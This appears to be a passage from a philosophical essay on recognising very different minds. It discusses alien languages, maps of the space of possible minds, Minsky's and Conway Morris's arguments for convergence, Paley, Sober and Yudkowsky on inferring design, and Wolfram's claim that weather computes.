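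We might be able to translate even a language with an unfamiliar structure. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Alien Structure* discusses a book in which the philosopher Matti Eklund imagines aliens whose language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives. He argues that it would be a miracle if all possible languages were familiar to us. Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, replies that we can borrow the aliens' meanings. If they use the word "flurg", we can introduce our own word for whatever it refers to. He thinks we could in principle represent anything the aliens can, but might lack the mental abilities to grasp what they say as directly as we grasp a sentence in our own language.

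A borrowed word gives us much less than an interpretation. Someone who uses "F" for whatever is in a locked box can talk about the contents without having any idea what they are. Still, Richardson, like Edward, separates what a language can express from what its speakers can understand, and Davidson's argument is only about what a language can express.

### Measuring without interpreting

Suppose engineers find a machine that beats them at chess, finds food they have hidden and repairs unfamiliar engines, but nobody can interpret its internal states. Success at such varied tasks, if the machine is also efficient, is good evidence of intelligence. This success doesn't show that the machine thinks, because even if the engineers can rule out a lookup table like Block's, they don't know whether the machine works with representations or reasons.

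Researchers could test whether a machine represents where food is by trying to make it go to the wrong place. They let it see food put under a cover on the left, then move the food to the right while it isn't looking. If the machine goes left, it may have kept an internal record of where the food was, which is now wrong. Suppose they then find an internal state that depends on which side the machine last saw the food. If switching that state sends the machine to the other side, they have good evidence of a representation. They don't need to imagine being the machine, or to understand most of what happens inside it.

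But the engineers have begun to interpret the machine, because they take one of its states to stand for food on the left. Davidson is right that showing the machine thinks requires at least some interpretation, since a score by itself shows only effective behaviour. However, the machine needn't agree with us about much, and the rest of its processing may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Searle could object that the state has only the meaning the engineers give it. But switching the state changes where the machine goes whatever the engineers call it, so they have discovered at least part of the state's role.

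The experiment works because the engineers have the concept of food and can move the food. If all of a machine's states stood for things we have no concept of, nobody would know what to move, and the machine would fail every test of this kind, however well it thought.

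## How far other minds could differ, and whether we would recognise their work

A machine whose every state stood for something we have no concept of would be an extreme example of a mind unlike ours. Bees, octopuses and chess programs also differ from people, and from one another, in too many ways to place on a single scale from "less human" to "more human". Some researchers therefore picture every possible mind as a point in a space with several dimensions, where similar minds lie close together.

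### The space of possible minds

The British philosopher Aaron Sloman described a space of possible minds in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). In the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's summary, this space includes the minds that evolved on Earth, those of any extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that someone might build. Sloman expected to find many boundaries in it, because there are many abilities that a system either has or lacks. He thought it was a mistake to look for a single boundary between things with minds and things without, and he also rejected the idea of a continuous progression from thermostats to people. On this view, a bee and a chess program need not rank above or below each other, since the bee can find its way home and the program can look ten moves ahead.

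Shanahan's *Conscious Exotica* (2016) maps the space of possible minds on two axes, how human-like a thing's behaviour is and its capacity for consciousness. A brick scores close to zero on both and a person scores high on both. Most people would place other animals in between, near the diagonal, but this is weak evidence that human-likeness and consciousness rise together in general, because those animals are all related to us. The map's two empty corners would hold a robot that chatted like a person but felt nothing, and a being with rich experience and utterly unfamiliar behaviour.

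Shanahan's map is useful because it separates human-likeness from consciousness, which people tend to conflate, but nobody knows how to measure consciousness. Consciousness may also need more than one axis. Shanahan himself suggests that awareness of one's surroundings and the capacity to suffer occur together in humans, but that an AI could have one without the other.

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, leave consciousness out and draw three maps with three axes each.

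| Space | What it contains | Axes |
|---|---|---|
| Basal | Cells, slime moulds, lab-grown tissues | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity |
| Neural | Animals, insect colonies, robots, AI programs | Agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents |
| Human–AI | People working or talking with machines | The machine's cognitive complexity, human control, depth of exchange |

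In all three spaces, known systems form clusters with large empty regions between them. Solé and colleagues think an empty region of the basal space may still contain possible minds. Evolution produces only designs that it can reach from existing ones and whose benefits outweigh the energy they use, and researchers mostly build with familiar materials. The human–AI space had a gap for decades because no machine combined high complexity with rich conversation until large language models did.

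The size of a gap means less than it seems to, though, because Solé and colleagues place systems only relative to one another and say that their spaces have no scale of distance. Drawing the map also requires deciding what counts as one system. Solé and colleagues treat a slime mould in a maze as a hybrid of an organism and the walls people built around it, because the walls narrow the routes that the mould can find.

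The gap they discuss most is in the neural space, where artificial systems have high computational complexity but little agency. They define agency as how much a system's own choices matter to its survival:

A = |∂J/∂π|

π is the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and J is its expected distance from breakdown, added up over time. A is large if changing the policy would change J a lot. Suppose a bacterium that swims towards food lives for ten hours on average, while one that swims at random lives for two. The bacterium's choices then change its average lifespan by eight hours. A laptop lasts five years whether it plays chess well or badly, so its choice of moves doesn't affect how long it lasts.

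This is close to Jonas's idea that an animal's search for food matters to the animal. Oddly, the measure would give the same program far more agency if the laptop's owner decided to smash the laptop whenever the program lost, and it would give a patient whose nurses met every need less agency than a neglected one. The measure depends on a system's circumstances as well as on the system itself, so part of the gap reflects how people treat machines, which they can copy, pause and restart.

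### One planet among several

Klowden and Tao (2026), an art scholar and a mathematician, recommend changing how we see human intelligence, much as astronomers changed how they saw the Earth. Ancient astronomers put the Earth at the centre of the universe and thought the heavens were made of something else. Later astronomers worked out that the Earth spins and orbits the Sun, which itself circles the centre of a galaxy. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao write that people have treated human intelligence as the centre of the cognitive universe and are now discovering, or creating, other "planets" of intelligence, comparable to ours in many ways and quite distinct in others. Nobody needs to decide which planet is the centre. A person can care more about the Earth than about Mars while accepting that the laws of physics favour neither, and can care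 about human thought in the same way.

They criticise the alternative of giving human intellect a special status that no machine could share, whatever it did. People who hold this view tend to defend a shrinking list of abilities as uniquely human. Chess was a respected test of intelligence until programs began to beat masters by searching through huge numbers of moves.

Klowden and Tao's discussion of mathematics suggests that a machine could work very differently from a person. They say that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell", meaning whether it seems to explain why the result is true. An AI trained only to be correct might produce "odorless" proofs, in which every step is valid but the reader learns very little. The program AlphaProof solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer confirmed were correct, though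 they contained redundant or inexplicable steps. People can therefore confirm that a piece of work succeeds without recognising the thinking behind it.

The comparison with planets is imperfect. Mars formed independently of the Earth, whereas today's AI models learned from vast amounts of human writing, so their likeness to us tells us little about minds that arose independently. Astronomers also know some laws that hold on every planet, and a Copernican view of minds would be more informative if we knew laws that hold for every mind.

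### Minsky's argument that aliens would think like us

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the American AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicts that we could converse with intelligent aliens, provided they wanted to cooperate, because they would have faced the same constraints we did.

His first argument is economic, because every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials. Suppose a scene has 50 features, each present or absent. There are 2^50 possible scenes, about a quadrillion, so a creature that remembered only whole scenes would almost never see the same one twice and could learn little from experience. A creature that divides scenes into objects can use what it learned about a rock yesterday when it sees the rock somewhere else. Minsky thinks aliens would, for similar reasons, need symbols for causes and goals, and would break hard problems into easier ones.

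Minsky's second argument, which he calls *sparseness*, is that some ideas have no simple alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow began to list all possible Turing machines, starting with the simplest. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules. Among the first few thousand, some machines stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that a mind that evolved by trying out simple processes would find counting long before it found any alternative.

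He also points out that nobody can change arithmetic slightly. If someone leaves out 4 and says that 2 + 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and once she has repaired everything else, she has only renamed the old numbers. If she instead treats 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 + 5 equals 3. Under this system, a shepherd who put four sheep with five others would record a flock of three.

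This is persuasive about arithmetic once a creature needs to count exactly, but the experiment is weaker evidence that every mind would start with arithmetic. Which processes count as simple depends on the machine, as Leike and Hutter showed for universal intelligence. A Turing machine works on strings of symbols, so adding a symbol is one of its easiest operations. In a body that works with chemical concentrations, comparing two amounts may be easier than counting. Slime moulds choose between routes by the ratio of the routes' lengths, and seem to get by without exact numbers.

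Minsky calls his own arguments "very weak", and he expects sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which have many variations. He concedes that aliens who had evolved far beyond us might have concerns we could not understand. He still hopes we could discuss with them how they keep track of time and space.

### Convergent evolution

The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris reaches a similar conclusion from the history of life. In *convergent evolution*, lineages independently evolve similar features. The standard example is the eyes of octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor lived about 550 million years ago and may have resembled a slug. Conway Morris argues in *Evolution* (2010) that convergence occurs at every level from molecules to social systems and cognition, because surprisingly few evolutionary options work.

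A long experiment on *E. coli* seems to count against Conway Morris's view. The biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues kept 12 populations of the bacterium, identical at the start, and after more than 30,000 generations one of them evolved the ability to feed on citrate. The researchers took this as evidence that small accidents can send evolution down different paths. Conway Morris accepts that the mutations were a matter of luck, but he replies that most other microorganisms can already use citrate, and that wild *E. coli* can do so with the help of plasmids, small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria. He therefore considers the accident "of only parochial relevance".

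The reply works for citrate because so many species use it, but it would not work for something that had evolved only once, and as far as anyone knows, only one species on Earth has built spaceships. Conway Morris can point to ingredients of human intelligence in other animals. The University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET so where is he* mentions playfulness in octopuses and some birds, which he takes as a sign that intelligence is an inevitable result of evolution. However, *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* calls the evidence for a general trend towards higher intelligence weak. Brains have grown in several groups of animals, but there are many exceptions, and random drift might explain the pattern.

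Conway Morris's prediction is also hard to square with the lack of contact from other intelligent species. He says that intelligent life will emerge in any habitable zone that doesn't boil or freeze, and that his argument holds even if this happens on only one in 100 planets with life. A million such planets would then produce 10,000 intelligent species. "We should not be alone, but we are," he says. In *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence* (2022), he still maintains both that something like a human was inevitable and that we are alone in the galaxy. A sceptic can cite the lack of contact as evidence against inevitability, but it is not strong evidence, because life may seldom begin at all, or aliens may have no interest in contacting anyone.

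More examples from Earth won't settle how far evolution repeats itself. Octopuses and humans inherited nerve cells and many genes from the same ancestor, so even their eyes did not evolve fully independently. *Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology*, a 2024 review, concludes that only data on extraterrestrial life could answer the question.

### Shared methods, different aims

If Minsky and Conway Morris are both right, aliens would have eyes, count, plan ahead and divide problems into parts. We could learn very little about what the aliens want from this convergence in methods. A chess player trying to win and a father trying to lose to his daughter without her noticing both have to look several moves ahead. Octopus eyes and human eyes focus light in much the same way, but an octopus uses its eyes to find crabs and a person may use hers to read a newspaper.

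Some aims would probably be common among evolved creatures, since a species whose members didn't care about food or danger would soon die out. But natural selection has favoured very different ways of treating offspring. Elephants look after their young for years, while Wade's flour beetles ate theirs. Both behaviours can help to spread genes, so an alien species could have evolved by natural selection and still have values that we would find horrible. Artificial minds might not share even the aims that help a species to survive.

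Convergence in experience would be harder still to establish. Conway Morris finds a counterpart to human disgust in leaf-cutter ants, because both responses help to avoid infection. The behaviour may well have converged, but that doesn't show that an ant *feels* anything when it avoids an infected leaf, since a washing machine that rejected dirty water would also reduce infection. In the abstract of his talk *Predicting extraterrestrials*, Conway Morris (2011) includes consciousness among the things for which he considers life on Earth an excellent guide. The examples of eyes and frogs don't support this, because biologists can compare two eyes by dissecting them but can't compare two experiences that way.

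Kevin Kelly, a historian of digital culture quoted in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, expects some traits of human thinking to be common among minds, just as many animals have two matching sides. He also thinks workable minds could have traits very unlike any that have evolved on Earth. This middle position seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far. It means that explorers might recognise how an alien device works but have no idea what it is for.

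### Paley's watch and Sober's objection

The English clergyman William Paley made the classic argument from a product to its maker in *Natural Theology* (1802). If he kicked a stone while crossing a heath, Paley wrote, he might suppose that it had always lain there. But a watch must have had a maker, he argued, because its parts are evidently shaped and put together for a purpose. He then applied the same reasoning to the eye. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* argues that Paley used the watch to work out how anyone recognises design and then treated the eye as a second case, although people usually read his argument as an analogy between eyes and watches.

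Darwin's theory gave eyes another explanation, but the form of the inference is still worth examining because people would have to use it on alien objects. One way to make it exact is to compare two probabilities:

Support for a maker = P(what we found | someone made it) ÷ P(what we found | nobody made it)

If the result is above 1, the find is evidence for a maker. A maker may still be improbable, because even an absurd theory can predict the evidence perfectly.

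Elliott Sober objects that we can't say how likely a maker was to produce an eye with the exact features we observe unless we know what the maker wanted and was able to do. Without that knowledge, he argues, we can get any probability from 0 to 1 by choosing suitable assumptions. Paley did not notice this problem with the watch because he already knew that people like to tell the time and can cut small gears. He had no comparable information about a maker of eyes.

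This is a serious objection to Paley, and it also threatens the wide view. The less a mind resembles ours, the less we know about its aims and abilities. According to a later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, inferring an alien civilisation from its traces could in principle be uncontroversial, and objections typically arise only when the supposed designer is "something more exotic or perhaps supernatural". But an alien could be quite exotic without being supernatural, so those objections could arise for aliens too.

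### Five stones on Mars

In the argument over whether evolution has a purpose, one reader imagined finding five stones in a straight line on Mars. Suppose two stones lie a metre apart in a one-square-metre patch, and each of the other three is equally likely to be anywhere in it. A strip extending one centimetre to either side of the line between the first two covers 2% of the patch. The chance that the other three stones all fall within the strip is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 125,000.

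Mars has about 144 trillion square metres of surface. If five stones lay in every square metre, over a billion such lines of stones would occur by chance alone. Wind, cracks and running water can also line up stones. The reader therefore did not count the stones by themselves as evidence of purpose, which seems right.

The numerator, the probability that Martians would leave this line of stones, is just as uncertain. If they always marked this spot with such a line, it would be 1, and the evidence would favour a maker by 125,000 to 1. If they only built circles, it would be 0, and the line would be evidence against a maker.

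Seeing a Martian put the stones there would not settle what they were for. The reader described three possibilities.

1. The Martian is highly intelligent and wants to mark the direction of sunrise at the solstice, or to show visitors from Earth that it understands the number five.
2. Members of its species often lay five stones in a row as part of reproduction, much as a bird builds a nest.
3. The Martian is highly intelligent and is working on a cure for a disease. Its species tends to line up stones while thinking hard, as a person might doodle.

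Any purpose behind the stones belongs to whatever put them there, so it can differ across the three cases even though the stones are the same. The reader who held that purpose exists only in the observer's mind took the identical stones as support, because learning more about Martians doesn't change the pattern on the ground. But an observer could learn about whatever put the stones there by moving one of them. A Martian that wanted to mark the sunrise would put it back in line, while one that was only fidgeting might leave it where it was.

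### The superconducting cable

Yudkowsky's example is a better test of Sober's objection because we get no hint of what the maker wanted. He imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a machine of gleaming metal. Gears mesh inside it, and large currents flow through flexible cables that superconduct at high temperatures. A superconductor has no electrical resistance, so it doesn't waste energy as heat the way a copper wire does. Yudkowsky has no idea what the machine does, but he is sure somebody designed it. How can he recognise a small target without knowing what it is?

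He answers that very different goals lead to some of the same smaller problems. Machines built to make medicines, music or cheesecake might all need to bring power from one place to another. The cable solves this problem extremely well, and almost any other arrangement of the same atoms would solve it badly or not at all. The gears transmit force, and hard metal keeps its shape for as long as the job lasts. An observer can measure how well the cable solves its problem, and so its optimisation power, without knowing the goal it serves.

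The inference does need one assumption about the maker, that its goals have some regularity, but this is far less than Sober seems to demand. A being that wanted something new and random at every instant would have no use for a lasting machine, and nobody could tell its successes from its failures. Suppose that only one in 1,000 machine-builders would ever want such a cable, and that natural processes would produce one by chance only once in a billion billion cases. The cable would then favour a maker over chance by a million billion to one. Sober could fairly question the figure of one in 1,000, which is a guess based on human engineers. But even if it were too high by a factor of a million, the cable would still favour a maker by a billion to one.

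The bottom half of the fraction is more troublesome. Several readers complained that Yudkowsky had come close to repeating Paley's argument. One of them noted that natural selection has already made gears. Young planthoppers, a kind of jumping insect, have meshing teeth on their hind legs that keep the legs in step. Natural selection has also produced electric eels, and an alien version of it might produce a superconducting cable. The probability of finding such a cable without an intelligent maker could therefore be much higher than chance suggests, so the cable is strong evidence of an optimisation process but much weaker evidence of intelligence.

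Knowing how long the work took would help us tell whether it was invented or evolved. Minsky says coral animals are not intelligent, even though their reefs are larger than the pyramids, because they cannot solve new kinds of problem. He thinks speed distinguishes intelligence, and estimates that evolution needed a trillion bird-years to discover flight, whereas people needed hundreds of person-years. The comparison slightly overstates people's speed, because they had already seen birds fly. Still, finding a few failed prototypes and one good cable on a planet would suggest an inventor, while finding cables that grew from seeds and varied slightly from one generation to the next would suggest selection.

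Observers also need to know what nature produces by itself. The arrangement of pine needles on a forest floor is very complex, but nobody takes it for design. Salt normally crystallises in cubes, so a salt crystal with twelve five-sided faces would make observers strongly suspect design, even though its shape is simple. On a planet with unfamiliar chemistry, explorers could mistake an ordinary mineral for a machine.

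Even a subproblem as common as durability has exceptions. One reader gave the example of a bomb, which is meant to fly apart, but its casing must hold together until the right moment, so its maker still has to make it durable for a while. A mind living in the currents of a gas planet might never need anything solid, and visitors looking for metal and gears would miss its work.

### Wolfram's intelligent weather

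The physicist Stephen Wolfram thinks people have overlooked minds much nearer to us. In the Wolfram Institute's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he imagines a spacecraft that finds a planet covered in complicated swirls, like Jupiter's Great Red Spot. It sends in a probe, the swirls change, it sends another, and a kind of conversation follows. Wolfram answers the objection that this is only physics by saying that a conversation with Earth would be too, even if a radio operator were answering.

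Wolfram's argument depends on what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of any other, including a human brain. He bases it on experiments with tiny programs. One of them, rule 30, works on a row of white and black cells, written here as 0 and 1. To make the next row, each cell takes its left neighbour's old value if the cell and its right neighbour were both 0, and the opposite of that value otherwise. Starting from a single 1, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. Later rows become so irregular that people use the program to generate random-looking numbers, and Wolfram says that we don't understand even fairly basic things about it.

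He concludes that the weather's computations are as sophisticated as ours, and that we should either call the weather an alien intelligence or stop regarding our own computations as special. He admits that there is no obvious way to attribute purposes or intentions to the weather.

Even if the principle is true, it may not support this conclusion. A laptop showing a screensaver could play chess with the right program, but it isn't playing chess. The air might be able to carry out any calculation if someone could set the position of every molecule and read off the answer, but that person would deserve most of the credit. What the weather could compute is also separate from how well it does anything. A brain and a storm might be equally hard to predict in detail, but a brain can learn to avoid a hot stove.

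Weather does poorly on the tests used so far. A slightly disturbed storm may end up hundreds of miles from where it would have gone, and nothing steers it back. The Great Red Spot does better, since it has lasted for well over a century despite collisions with smaller storms, which makes it persistent in the way that a ball in a bowl is. Storms also carry heat from warm places to cold ones, but, as with the lectern, calling this their goal predicts nothing beyond what we already expect from the fact that heat flows that way.

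Wolfram could answer that the weather has goals too remote from ours for anyone to notice. Nobody can completely rule this out, but nobody can rule it out for a puddle either. The finder of Yudkowsky's machine had reason to suspect an unknown goal, because the machine contained an excellent solution to a recognisable problem. Until someone finds a similar solution in a storm, the storm's complexity is no reason to think it is trying to do anything. If intelligence is the ability to reach goals efficiently across varied problems, a computation without a goal cannot be intelligent.

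When someone asked Minsky about the intelligence of "storms and streams", he replied that if one can't say how it resembles ours, "it makes no sense to use the same word". The resemblance he was asking for was in the ability to solve hard problems, which a very strange being could have.

Pluralism about intelligence is a more modest theory, but it faces a version of the same worry. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts the view that intelligence is one universal capacity with *pluralism*, the view that there are many kinds that nobody can rank. Desert ants find their way home across bare ground by tracking the distance and direction they have walked, a method that would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. A pluralist says that each method is intelligent in its own setting. Oldenburg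 and colleagues point out that every species that survives would then be intelligent, so the word would no longer distinguish anything.

Pluralists can still distinguish creatures by which problems each one solves and how it copes when someone changes them. An experimenter can carry an ant to a new starting point and see whether it gets home. Wolfram's position is harder to defend. Differences of degree could keep such a broad word useful, as they might for the ball in the bowl, but under his principle nearly all complicated processes are equally sophisticated, so their degree of sophistication would not distinguish them.
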